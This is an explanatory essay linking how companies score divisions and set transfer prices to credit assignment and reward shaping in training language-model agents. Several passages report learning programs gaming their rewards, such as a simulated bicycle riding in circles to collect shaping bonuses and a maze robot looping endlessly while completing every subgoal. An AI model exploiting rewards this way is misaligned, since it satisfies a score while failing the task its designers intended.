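# How organizations misassign credit to their units, and what this teaches about dividing reward among AI agents

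## Why a joint result gets divided among the parts that produced it

A company earns one profit from the work of many departments. Similarly, an AI system made of several agents (language models that work through tasks by themselves, step by step) produces one report or one piece of software. The people in charge usually want to know which part did well, which part deserves more money or computing power, and what each part should do differently next time, so they give each part its own score. Management accountants have worked on such scores for about a century. AI researchers study a closely related problem called credit assignment, which means working out how much each part or step contributed to a result. In both fields, the problem is hard mainly because the parts affect one another's results. Here, "unit" means any part that somebody scores separately, whether it is a division of a company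 or an agent in an AI system.

### Divisions, responsibility centres and control

Owners traditionally organized their companies by function, with separate departments for marketing, finance and production. LibreTexts' *Responsibility Centers* recounts that large companies have more recently tended to organize by product line, with one division for electrical products, say, and another for food. In such a multidivisional company, each division runs much of its own business under a common head office. The usual argument for this arrangement is about information. Drury (2018), in the textbook chapter *Management Control Systems*, holds that the central managers of most firms cannot have all the relevant information, or the time, to make detailed plans for the whole organization. Head office therefore leaves the decisions to the divisions and monitors how they perform, so it needs separate results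 for each one.

Accountants call a unit whose manager is responsible for its performance a responsibility centre. The manager of a cost centre, such as a machining department, is responsible only for costs, and the manager of a revenue centre, such as a regional sales office, only for revenues. The manager of a profit centre is responsible for both and is normally free to set prices and choose suppliers. The manager of an investment centre also decides on capital spending, so head office compares the unit's profit with the capital behind it, often using return on investment (ROI), which is profit divided by the assets the unit uses. Some units fit this scheme badly. The output of an advertising or research department is hard to measure in money, and staying within budget is poor evidence that the spending did any good.

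The standard rule for scoring managers is the controllability principle, which charges them only with what they can significantly influence. LibreTexts' *Responsibility Accounting in Management* gives the example of a company in which only the president may approve large spending on buildings and equipment. A store manager's score should therefore exclude depreciation, the yearly charge for the wear of those assets. In 1965, the accounting scholar David Solomons called the principle "almost a self-evident proposition". *Noncontrollable Costs and Responsibility Accounting* (1985) quotes him but observes that firms often ignore the principle, for instance by basing division managers' pay partly on capacity costs the managers cannot control. The paper looks for a good reason why a firm might do so.

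One source of trouble is that control comes in degrees. A factory manager cannot set the price of steel but can look for a substitute, and Drury points out that a company that excuses the manager from the price also removes the motive to look. People also disagree about how much control a manager has. In four experiments, Gay, Jackson and colleagues found that superiors and subordinates can judge the same outcome differently even when its actual controllability is the same (*Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*). The principle also may not always be good for motivation. Schuhmacher, Burkert, Fischer and Hoos surveyed 432 business managers and argue that less controllable measures can have positive effects as well as the stress that the literature usually blames on them (summarized in Goizueta Business School's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior*).

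Accountants have ways to exclude factors outside a manager's control when they judge the manager's performance. The simplest is a flexible budget, which adjusts the cost allowance to actual output. In Drury's example, a budget allows £100,000 of variable costs for 20,000 units, but the factory makes 24,000 units for £105,000. The manager has overspent the original budget by £5,000. At £5 a unit, however, the allowance for 24,000 units is £120,000, so the manager has spent £15,000 less than allowed. Another method is relative performance evaluation, which compares a centre with others that do similar work in similar conditions, so that factors affecting all of them cancel out.

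Neither device helps much when one unit's work affects another unit's figures. OpenStax's *Describe the Types of Responsibility Centers* describes an invented department store during a snowy December. The cleaners, a cost centre, ran $980 over budget on overtime, salt, mops and buckets. The children's clothing department, a profit centre, beat its budgeted profit by $3,891, and management credited part of the good month to the cleaners, who had kept the entrances clear and safe. After investigating the overspend, management sensibly took no action and praised the head cleaner. The two reports alone show only an overspend in one unit and a gain in the other, so a bonus scheme tied mechanically to them would have penalized the cleaners for helping the store.

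### How a model learns from a single reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task. The system chooses what to do next according to a rule called a policy. In a language model, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. A grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. This requires a way to tell good results from bad ones, but nobody has to show the model how to do the task.

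A raw reward is hard to read, however, since a correct answer to an easy question is no great achievement. The algorithm needs a baseline, some idea of what score to expect. An older method, proximal policy optimization, gets its baseline by training a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the reward. Shao and colleagues did away with the second model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group is the baseline. If the *G* attempts earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, attempt *i* gets the advantage

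$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Say the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the first attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely. A cap limits how far one update can go, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference version of itself.

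In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used this method with 16 attempts per question and simple rules that gave points for a correct final answer and for the required format. During training, the accuracy of the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The group comparison works much like relative performance evaluation in a company. All the attempts face the same question, so its difficulty cancels out. But if every attempt earns the same reward, as *RePO* (2025) points out, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is a particular problem with questions that are far too easy or far too hard. GRPO also compares only whole attempts, not the parts of one attempt, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. *Range-GRPO* (2026) still presents this as the standard form of the method, though it builds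 on a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. So if an answer goes off track for a page and then recovers, training reinforces the digression along with the recovery. Some of this averages out over many attempts, because useless steps appear in failed answers as well as successful ones, and the results on mathematics show that the rough method can work well. Shao and colleagues also tried a finer method, in which a separate reward model scores each step of the reasoning and each token gets credit for the steps that finish after it.

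### Agents, tool calls and Minsky's problem

A tool call is a request from a model to an outside program, for instance to run a web search or execute code. The model then reads the output. An agent may make dozens of these calls in a row. In larger systems one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among subagents and combines their results. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes each subagent as having its own tools, instructions and context window (the text that a model can take into account at one time). A subagent is not very different from a tool. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool call with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

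An orchestrator makes the kinds of decisions a manager makes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists five: when to create a subagent, whom to give the work to, how the agents should communicate, how to combine what they return, and when to stop. The teams can be as large as the one in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), where a lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The lead's instructions were to split the problem into parts and assign them. That task was unusually easy to divide, since the team had 60 separate statements to prove and a grader could check each one.

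Anthropic finds that businesses too often give each of their teams its own subagent, so the software ends up copying the organization chart. It advises merging many of these subagents into one agent, which in its comparisons frequently gave better quality, often at lower cost. The question of how to divide the reward arises after someone has chosen to divide the work.

A single reward is much less informative when the run is long. A second survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), puts a single reasoned answer at about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, and an agent's run at 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely more than 100,000 tokens in total. If such a run fails because of one bad tool call in its third turn, the dozens of correct actions that followed get the same penalty as the mistake.

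Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic statement of this problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A program makes a vast number of internal decisions during a game of chess, but the only verdict is a win or a loss. Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" If there were a million decisions, each could get a millionth of the credit. Minsky replied that this works only where the decisions are sufficiently independent of each other, and that machines whose decisions are that independent are weak problem-solvers.

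R. M. Friedberg built a program that tried to learn to write very simple computer programs, 64 instructions long. Whenever a whole program succeeded, the learning rule reinforced each of its instructions separately. The machine solved some extremely easy problems, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky thought the credit for a working program could go only to groups of instructions that do a job together, so scoring single instructions was bound to work badly. He adopted Allen Newell's remedy of breaking the problem into goals and subgoals and reinforcing success at each, which requires someone to know which subgoals help solve the problem.

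*From T-Mazes to Labyrinths* (Denrell, Fang and Levinthal, 2004) applies Minsky's credit assignment problem to organizations. In its model, only the last action in a series is rewarded, and people learn to value an earlier action if it leads to a position they already believe is promising. The organization improved faster when it credited a longer chain of earlier actions, but it also risked crediting actions that had nothing to do with the success. The model leaves out incentives by assuming that everyone does what they believe is best for the organization, which may not be true of managers whose pay depends on a score.

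### Two units and a result of 100

A small example, with invented figures, will serve for all the arguments about how to divide a result.

| Units at work | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A alone | 20 |
| B alone | 40 |
| A and B together | 100 |

Suppose A and B are two divisions of a company, one making electric motors and the other making pumps. Alone, the motor division earns $20 million a year selling standard motors to outside customers, and the pump division earns $40 million using motors bought elsewhere. When the motor division designs motors specially for the pumps, the company earns $100 million. A and B could also be a search agent and a writing agent whose research report is graded out of 100. The search agent's sources alone get 20, a report the writing agent composes from memory gets 40, and a report it bases on those sources gets 100.

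If we score each unit by what it achieves alone, the scores add up to 20 + 40 = 60. The result was 100, so 40 remains unassigned.

How to treat the extra $40 million depends partly on what the scores are for, and people tend to confuse three purposes. The first is to explain what happened. It is a good explanation of the $40 million to say that the motors fit the pumps, and this explanation needs no figure for either division. The second is to decide where to put resources. A head office with another $10 million to invest needs to know how much that sum would add in motors and how much in pumps. It can't learn this from the table, which covers only cases where a whole division is present or absent. The third is to motivate a manager or train an agent. A score serves this purpose only if it changes behaviour for the better, which even an accurate score may not do.

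A cost can matter for one purpose and not for another. The store manager's depreciation charge belongs in a decision about where to open the next store but not in the manager's bonus. *A teaching note on the controllability "Principle" and performance measurement* uses numerical examples to show that, for intermediate tasks such as preparing items for final assembly, a measure can be informative about what an employee did without being useful for evaluating that employee. A search agent's work is an intermediate task of this kind. For AI training, Zhang warns against merging how well a step predicts success, how plausible it looks, and the difference it actually made to the outcome into one number called "credit".

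People who have to divide a joint result take one of four approaches or combine them. Some reward each unit on its own measure, such as a division's profit or the share of a search agent's results that are relevant. Some put a price on what passes between units, so that a motor counts as a sale for the division that supplies it and a purchase for the division that receives it. People using either approach may also trace shared costs to the activities that cause them. Others credit each unit with the difference between the result with it and the result without it. Still others reward every unit on the whole result and use separate scores only to judge and correct the parts.

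## Position one: give each unit a measure of its own

The usual argument for having divisions is that local managers know things head office can't. Supporters of separate measures conclude that head office should give each manager a goal and let the manager choose how to reach it. A separate measure also depends mostly on the unit's own work, so a manager who improves the unit can see the improvement in the score.

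The classic number is ROI. The chemical company DuPont used it from early in the twentieth century to compare its businesses, and General Motors, in which DuPont had bought a large stake, took it up in the 1920s. It let a small head office compare a maker of cheap cars with a maker of expensive ones, and send money to whichever earned more on it, without running either. DuPont's managers also split the ratio in two:

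$$\text{ROI} = \frac{\text{profit}}{\text{sales}} \times \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{assets}}$$

A division can therefore raise its ROI by earning more on each sale or by selling more with the same assets, and its manager can decide which is easier.

### Why a manager refuses a good project

Suppose a division earns 20 a year on assets of 100, an ROI of 20%, and the company's capital costs 10% a year (the return its lenders and shareholders expect). The division's manager finds a project that needs 50 of new assets and will earn 7.5 a year, a return of 15%. The company should want this project because it returns more than the capital costs. But the division would then earn 27.5 on assets of 150, and its ROI would fall to 18.3%, so a manager whose bonus depends on ROI refuses. Managers of more profitable divisions have reason to turn down even more good projects, since any project that returns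 less than a division's current ROI will lower it.

The same manager also has a reason to sell good assets. Suppose 40 of the original 100 earn 6 a year, again a 15% return. If the manager sells them, the division earns 14 on assets of 60 and its ROI rises to 23.3%, but the company has given up assets that earned more than their cost of capital.

Residual income avoids both mistakes. It is profit minus a charge for capital, so the division starts with 20 − 10 = 10. The new project would raise this to 27.5 − 15 = 12.5, and the sale would reduce it to 14 − 6 = 8. A manager judged on residual income therefore gains from accepting the project and loses from selling the assets.

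Solomons made this case in 1965, and accounting textbooks have taught it ever since. Balachandran (2006), in *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?*, sets out the full argument, which also covers managers paid on plain earnings, who have the opposite problem. Ordinary accounts deduct interest on debt but not the cost of shareholders' money, so a project returning 5% raises earnings if the company can borrow at 4%, even though the company's capital as a whole costs 10%. We would therefore expect managers to invest too little under ROI, too much under earnings, and an amount in between under residual income.

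The best-known version of residual income is economic value added, or EVA, a trademark of the consulting firm Stern Stewart. Biddle, Bowen and Wallace, in *Evidence on EVA®*, count more than 300 client companies, among them Coca-Cola and Siemens. Stern Stewart has over 160 possible adjustments to make to the accounts before it deducts the capital charge, though most clients use only a few. One adjustment treats research spending as an asset and spreads its cost over several years. Ordinary accounts deduct that spending in the year it happens, so a manager can raise this year's profit by cutting research.

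### What companies did after they changed the measure

In 1997, James Wallace tested whether executives respond to such pay. He compared 40 companies that had adopted pay plans using residual income with 40 similar companies that had kept their old plans. Biddle and colleagues report that, relative to the second group, the adopters doubled their sales of assets, cut new investment by 21% and raised their sales per dollar of assets by 14%. They also spent 112% more per share on buying back shares, which returns spare capital to the owners. Their residual income rose by an average of nearly $190 million a year.

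So executives do respond, but it is harder to say whether their response benefited the owners. A 21% fall in investment may include projects that were worth doing. The companies also chose to adopt the plans, perhaps because their executives already expected good years, and some may have reorganized at the same time. Biddle and colleagues leave open whether shareholders gained.

Balachandran's study is a better test of Solomons' argument, because it separates companies by the measure they used before. Of 147 companies that adopted residual income and had usable accounts, 67 had previously paid executives on earnings and 56 on ROI (he couldn't identify the old measure for the other 24). The companies as a whole showed no change in investment, but those that had used earnings moved towards less investment and those that had used ROI towards more, as the textbooks predict. The two groups differed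 by 5.3% to 6.2% of assets, depending on the method of comparison, but the change in each group alone was often too small to distinguish from chance.

This also helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Wallace found that investment fell. Balachandran could identify the old measure for 30 of the companies in Wallace's sample, and 18 of those had used earnings. A 1999 study by Kleiman found no fall, and its sample was split almost evenly between companies that had used earnings and companies that had used something else.

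A measure can influence managers without being much use to investors. Across 6,174 company-years, Biddle and colleagues found that ordinary net income accounted for about 13% of the variation in share returns, against about 6% for EVA. They see no conflict between this result and EVA's influence on managers, since motivating managers and informing the market are different uses of a measure.

All this evidence is about the pay of top executives, who are scored on the whole company. It supports a charge for capital, but we can learn little from it about how one division affects another, because a company-wide figure already includes both. Biddle and colleagues do give one anecdote from inside a company. A large manufacturer on the American west coast gave its purchasing group a reason to get low prices for parts but little reason to keep stocks small. After the company adopted EVA, senior managers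 moved much of the buying to wholesalers, who accepted smaller orders, and were reportedly willing to pay up to 15% more for the parts. The purchasing group had probably done well on its own measure, and the cost of its large stocks was noticed only by managers who looked at the whole company.

### Managers who leave before the results arrive

A yearly score also divides a result over time. A large order for new aircraft may take five or ten years to show up in Boeing's sales or EVA, and by then another manager may be in charge. Accountants call this the horizon problem. A manager who expects to leave soon has a reason to cut spending that would pay off later.

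The standard evidence is *Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991), which found that chief executives spent less on research and development in their last years in office. Later evidence is mixed. *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* (1992) started from the same prediction but found that spending on research and advertising tended to be largest in a chief executive's final years. NBER's *CEO Investment Cycles* also points the other way. It found that yearly investment relative to the capital stock was about 6 percentage points lower in a chief executive's first three years than later.

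The clearest support comes from a study of chief executives on fixed-term contracts, who know when their term will end. Investment fell by 8% in the second-to-last year of the contract and by another 9% in the last, according to a summary in strategy+business.

Researchers also disagree about why the cuts happen. A company in trouble may cut research and replace its chief executive for the same reason. And research spending is public, as *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out, so a board can see a cut and respond. There is evidence that boards do so by changing the pay of executives close to retirement. Executives are surely tempted to cut research, but the evidence doesn't show that they generally give in.

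### Managers and subtasks inside a learning program

AI researchers have built programs on the same principle of local goals and local freedom. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes an extreme example, a program that had to find a goal in a maze. Dayan and Hinton divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, and put a separate learner in charge of each region at each level. A higher learner, called a manager, could order the learner below it to move to a neighbouring region or to search the present one. Only the learners at the bottom took steps in the maze.

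The arrangement has two rules. Under "reward hiding", a sub-manager earns its reward by carrying out its order, even a mistaken one, and earns nothing if it disobeys, even if it happens to achieve its manager's aim. Under "information hiding", a sub-manager has no information about the order its manager received, and the higher levels have none about how the lower ones carried out their orders. The lower levels can therefore learn to move around well before the program has ever found the goal.

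In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal program learned more slowly at first than an ordinary program with a single learner, then overtook it. The same thing happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, because the feudal program had learned to travel between regions. They had made little effort to tune either program, so the size of the advantage doesn't mean much. They also acknowledged that each sub-manager has to learn to carry out every possible order, useful or not, and that the division into squares sometimes led the program the wrong way, such as north at one spot where south was better.

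Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies*, applied the idea to a team of agents. Workers rewarded for reaching their manager's subgoals did substantially better than agents that shared a single reward, and the method worked particularly well on larger problems. The result depended on the strong assumption that the manager had an adequate set of subgoals to choose from.

Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) describes a later method, MAXQ, that makes it possible to state exactly what goes wrong when the subgoals are poor. A programmer divides a task into subtasks, says when each one ends, and can attach an extra reward, called a pseudo-reward, to the different ways of ending it.

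In Dietterich's example, a taxi fetches a passenger and delivers them. The reward is −2 for fetching, −8 for driving to the destination, and 20 for completing the delivery. The value of the starting position is 10, the sum of −2 for fetching and 12 for everything after it. Unlike the 20 and 40 of the two divisions, these parts add up exactly, because the second covers everything that follows the first subtask.

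Dietterich distinguishes two standards for a divided task:

- A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of all the policies that fit the programmer's division into subtasks.
- A policy is *recursively optimal* if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given how the subtasks below it behave.

MAXQ aims for the second, weaker standard. This standard is attractive because the program can learn a subtask without regard to where it will be used, and then reuse it elsewhere.

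A maze with two rooms shows the difference. A robot in the left room has to reach a goal in the right room, and each move earns a reward of −1. The programmer defines two subtasks: leaving the left room and then walking to the goal. In the table, the distances beyond the doors come from Dietterich, and those inside the left room are invented.

| Way out | Moves to leave the left room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
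|---|---|---|---|
| Lower door | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Upper door | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The shortest way out of the room is through the lower door, which takes 2 moves, and the shortest route from there to the goal takes 6. The robot therefore solves both subtasks perfectly but takes 8 moves in total, when it could reach the goal in 6. This makes its policy recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

The programmer can fix this with pseudo-rewards of −2 for leaving by the upper door and −6 for leaving by the lower one. The upper door then scores −4 − 2 = −6 and the lower door −2 − 6 = −8, so the robot takes the upper door. But these pseudo-rewards are the values of what comes after the subtask, so the programmer has to know or guess part of the solution to the whole task. A program can start from guesses and correct them, but it must then solve the divided problem repeatedly, which isn't always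 faster than solving the undivided one.

Carelessly chosen subgoals can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, which is worse than wasting two moves. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer counts the second subtask as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot leaves the right room, then leaves the left room, and repeats this forever while completing every subtask.

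The motor division from the earlier example is in much the same position as the robot. Suppose designing special motors for the pumps would take engineers away from its standard motors and cut its own profit from $20 million to $15 million. If head office scores the division only on sales to outside customers, its manager will refuse to design them. The pump division then buys its motors elsewhere. Both managers have done the best they can on their own measures, but the company earns $60 million instead of $100 million. Residual income doesn't help, because the cost of capital isn't the cause of the problem.

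### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

A less drastic option is to keep the reward for the whole task and add bonuses for progress along the way, which researchers call reward shaping. This can also go wrong. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal and didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the bonus on every lap.

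Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that can't cause this. The designer gives every state *s* of the task a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the learner moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it gets the added reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take γ = 1. A move from a state with potential 3 to one with potential 6 earns 3, the move back costs 3, and a full circle earns nothing.

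The same cancellation happens over any run. If we add up the discounted bonuses for *T* steps, all the potentials in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task ends in a state with potential zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the task never ends, the last term shrinks to zero and the result is the same. The learner can't change where it started, so the bonuses shift every policy's total by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

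Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change to the rewards, apart from simple rescaling, may make an inferior policy score best. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, later proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that uses the potentials as its initial estimates. The potentials therefore guide the learner's search. The ideal potential for each state is its true value, as with the −2 and −6 that repaired the two-room maze.

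Residual income turns out to have the same form. Take a business with no debt that pays its owners cash $D_t$ in year *t* and has a book value (the value of its assets in the accounts) of $B_t$ at the end of the year. Its profit is the cash it paid out plus the growth in book value, $D_t + B_t - B_{t-1}$. If we subtract a capital charge of $kB_{t-1}$, where *k* is the cost of capital, and write γ for 1/(1 + *k*), we get

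$$\gamma\,\text{RI}_t = \gamma D_t + \left(\gamma B_t - B_{t-1}\right)$$

The part in brackets is a shaping bonus with book value as its potential. The bonuses cancel over the whole life of the business, except for the starting book value, and only the cash counts.

This also explains the horizon problem. A manager who leaves before the bonuses have cancelled keeps credit for the book value on that day. Ordinary accounting rules usually give unfinished research a book value of zero, so research looks like pure cost to a manager about to leave. EVA's adjustment records the research as an asset, which gives that manager some credit for it.

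The theorem covers only bonuses added to the reward for the whole task. This limit matters for position one, because the theorem's guarantee does not apply to a division or an agent that is rewarded only on its own measure.

### Subgoal rewards for language-model agents

Recent methods for training language-model agents mostly respect this limit by combining subgoal rewards with the reward for the whole task. One reason for adding subgoal rewards is that a single final reward is wasteful. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as finding an object and heating it. Between 39% and 47% of the attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and under GRPO they received the same zero reward as attempts that reached none. At the worst point in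 training, over 40% of the actions that the agent repeated in identical situations got credit in one attempt and blame in another.

The BEACON method cuts each attempt into segments at milestones, such as picking up an object. Actions in a completed segment earn a reward, and those closer to the milestone earn more. BEACON compares each segment only with the same segment in other attempts that got as far, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt. On the longest tasks, BEACON succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for GRPO and 79.5% for the best rival method.

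BEACON doesn't use the potential form, so it lacks that guarantee. It relies on the assumption that once the agent has reached a milestone, it hardly matters how it got there. This is close to Minsky's condition that decisions must be sufficiently independent. The assumption is reasonable for household tasks, since once the agent is holding a plate, it makes little difference where it found it. It would fail in the two-room maze, where leaving the room is a natural milestone but the choice of door determines how far the robot still has to go.

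Other designs try to limit the damage from bad subgoals. *HIPIF* (2026) gives an agent one reward for choosing a workable subgoal and another for carrying it out without getting stuck in a loop, which separates bad subgoals from bad execution during training. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) warn that simple rewards for partial progress are often biased and produce worse policies. They propose an unbiased reward for segments. With it, a model improved on extremely hard mathematics problems where rewarding only the final answer had produced no progress.

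The method closest to Ng and colleagues' theorem is MiRA, by Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. It trains agents to do tasks on websites. A larger model writes a list of subgoals for each task, and a second network learns to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far along the agent is. Each step then earns a bonus in proportion to the rise in this estimate. The theorem's strict guarantee no longer holds, because the estimate keeps changing during training and the formula leaves out γ. The researchers accept this to keep the method practical. On a test of 165 tasks, the model completed 43.0% with MiRA and 35.1% with WebRL, an earlier method without subgoal rewards, a difference of 13 tasks.

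They also checked how well the subgoals matched the real aim. When an agent completed every subgoal, it had also completed the task 79% of the time. About 40% of successful runs had skipped at least one subgoal. Rewarding subgoals alone would therefore have given full reward to some failed runs and less to many successful ones. MiRA can tolerate this mismatch because it also rewards the agent separately for finishing the task.

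BEACON and MiRA each train a single agent and divide its work over time. There is far less research on dividing reward between agents, and only 4 of the 56 main credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey are for several agents. A single agent that reaches a subgoal in an awkward way has to deal with the consequences itself, and they affect the reward for the whole task. But in a team where each agent has only its own measure, a search agent can meet all its subgoals and still hand over sources that the writing agent can't use.

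## Position two: put a price on what passes between units

The motor division's manager refuses to design special motors for the pump division because doing so would reduce the motor division's profit by $5 million a year. That reason disappears if the pump division pays enough for them. At a price of $20 million a year, the motor division earns 15 + 20 = $35 million instead of $20 million, and the pump division earns 85 − 20 = $65 million instead of $40 million. Both managers then prefer that the special motors be made, which earns the company $100 million.

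Accountants call this price a transfer price. *Behavioural Aspects of Transfer Pricing in U.K. Decentralised Companies* (Mehafdi, 1990) defines it in the usual way, as the money value a company assigns to goods and services that pass between its own units. The price moves profit between the units' accounts and by itself adds nothing to the company's total, but it matters because managers act on those accounts.

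But the $20 million was arbitrary. Any payment between $5 million and $45 million would leave both divisions better off than before. At $5 million, nearly all the credit for the extra $40 million goes to pumps, and at $45 million nearly all of it goes to motors, yet the company does the same thing in both cases.

### Hirshleifer's rule

The standard theory of how to set this price comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956). *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, summarizes the theory as saying that a company does best when it uses the product's market price or, if there is none, the marginal cost to the division that makes it (the cost of making one more item).

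Take a company with a battery division and a drill division (the figures are invented). One more battery costs $10 to make. The battery division also has fixed costs of $200 a day, which stay the same however many batteries it makes. The drill division can sell *Q* drills a day at a price of *P* = 50 − *Q* dollars, so it has to lower its price to sell more. To keep the sums short, suppose each drill needs one battery and has no other cost. If the drill division pays *t* for each battery, its daily profit is

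$$(50 - Q - t)\,Q$$

which is largest when *Q* = (50 − *t*)/2. The daily results at three different prices are:

| Price of a battery | Drills sold | Battery division's profit | Drill division's profit | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20 | −$200 | $400 | $200 |
| $20 | 15 | −$50 | $225 | $175 |
| $30 | 10 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

At $10, the drill manager chooses to sell 20 drills. This is also best for the company, because each drill after the 20th would add less revenue than the $10 its battery costs. The manager doesn't need to know how the other division makes batteries.

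Many companies would charge the full cost instead. At 20 batteries a day, the fixed costs come to $10 a battery, so the full cost is $20. But at that price the drill manager orders only 15, and the company earns $25 a day less than it could. The battery division still doesn't break even, because spreading the same fixed costs over fewer batteries raises its full cost to $23.33. If the accountants raise the price to match, the drill manager orders even fewer. The price eventually settles at $30, where the company earns half of what it could.

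The $10 price therefore leads to the right decision, but it makes the accounts useless for judging the two divisions. The battery division shows a loss of $200 a day, while the drill division shows a profit twice as large as the company's. A head office that relied on these figures might close the battery division, and the company would lose its entire profit if the drill division couldn't get batteries anywhere else.

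The textbook chapter *Transfer Pricing* describes managers' complaints about pricing at marginal cost. When average cost is above marginal cost, the supplier's manager objects to working at a loss, and when it is below, the buyer's manager objects to paying more than the item costs on average. The chapter still recommends marginal cost in this situation because it leads to the best decisions for the whole company.

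One repair is to add a fixed fee. The drill division pays $10 for each battery, plus $300 a day for access to the battery division. The fee doesn't affect how many drills it is best to sell, so the company still earns $200, and each division now shows a profit of $100. But any fee between $200 and $400 would keep both divisions from making a loss. The theory determines the price of a battery but not the fee, so head office has to set the fee or the divisions have to bargain over it, and the result determines who gets the credit.

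Another repair is to use two prices at once, which accountants call dual pricing. Head office charges the drill division $10 a battery and credits the battery division with $20. The drill manager still orders 20, and the battery division breaks even. But the divisions' profits now add up to $400 while the company earned $200, so head office has to carry the $200 difference in its own account. If head office credits the battery division with its actual full cost, the battery manager also has less reason to keep costs down, and the buyer no longer complains about them.

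### When a market sets the price

Accountants argue much less about the price when outsiders trade the same product. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006) report virtual agreement in the literature that divisions should charge each other the market price if the outside market is competitive.

Suppose the battery division can make 30 batteries a day, and outside customers will buy any number of them at $18. A battery that goes into a drill now costs the company $18, because it could have sold that battery to someone else. At a transfer price of $18, the drill division takes 16 batteries and earns $256. The battery division sells the other 14 to outside customers. It earns $8 on each of its 30 batteries, which leaves a total of $40 after fixed costs. The company's total profit is $296. If head office set the transfer price at $10 instead, the drill division would take 20 batteries and the company's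 total profit would fall to $280.

The divisional profits are also believable here. If the divisions were separate companies, the battery maker would sell everything outside and earn $40, and the drill maker would buy its batteries outside and earn $256. These are the same figures as before, and they again total $296.

The market price divides the profit correctly only because neither division needs the other, so there is no joint gain to divide. The motor and pump divisions do need each other, because their extra $40 million comes from motors that nobody else makes or buys. Companies often keep two activities in-house because an outside market would serve them badly, so good market prices are likely to exist where head office least needs a transfer price.

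### Who knows the marginal cost?

Without a market, Hirshleifer's rule requires head office to know the supplier's marginal cost. The supplier's manager knows it best and gains from overstating it. Bonin (1978), in *On the manipulation of transfer prices in a static environment*, observes that economists commonly accepted marginal cost as the correct price, while Western corporations and socialist planned economies mostly used some form of average cost. The economist H. Enzer had even claimed that average cost was correct once managers could choose their production methods and manipulate the figures. Mehafdi, after reviewing the theory and many earlier surveys, blames the gap between theory and practice on researchers who studied the price separately from the responsibilities of the managers who have to work with it.

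If head office can't check the supplier's cost figure, the supplier effectively sets the price. In the battery example, the supplier's manager would report a cost of $30, because that price earns the battery division the most. The drill division would then buy 10 batteries, and the company would earn $100 instead of $200.

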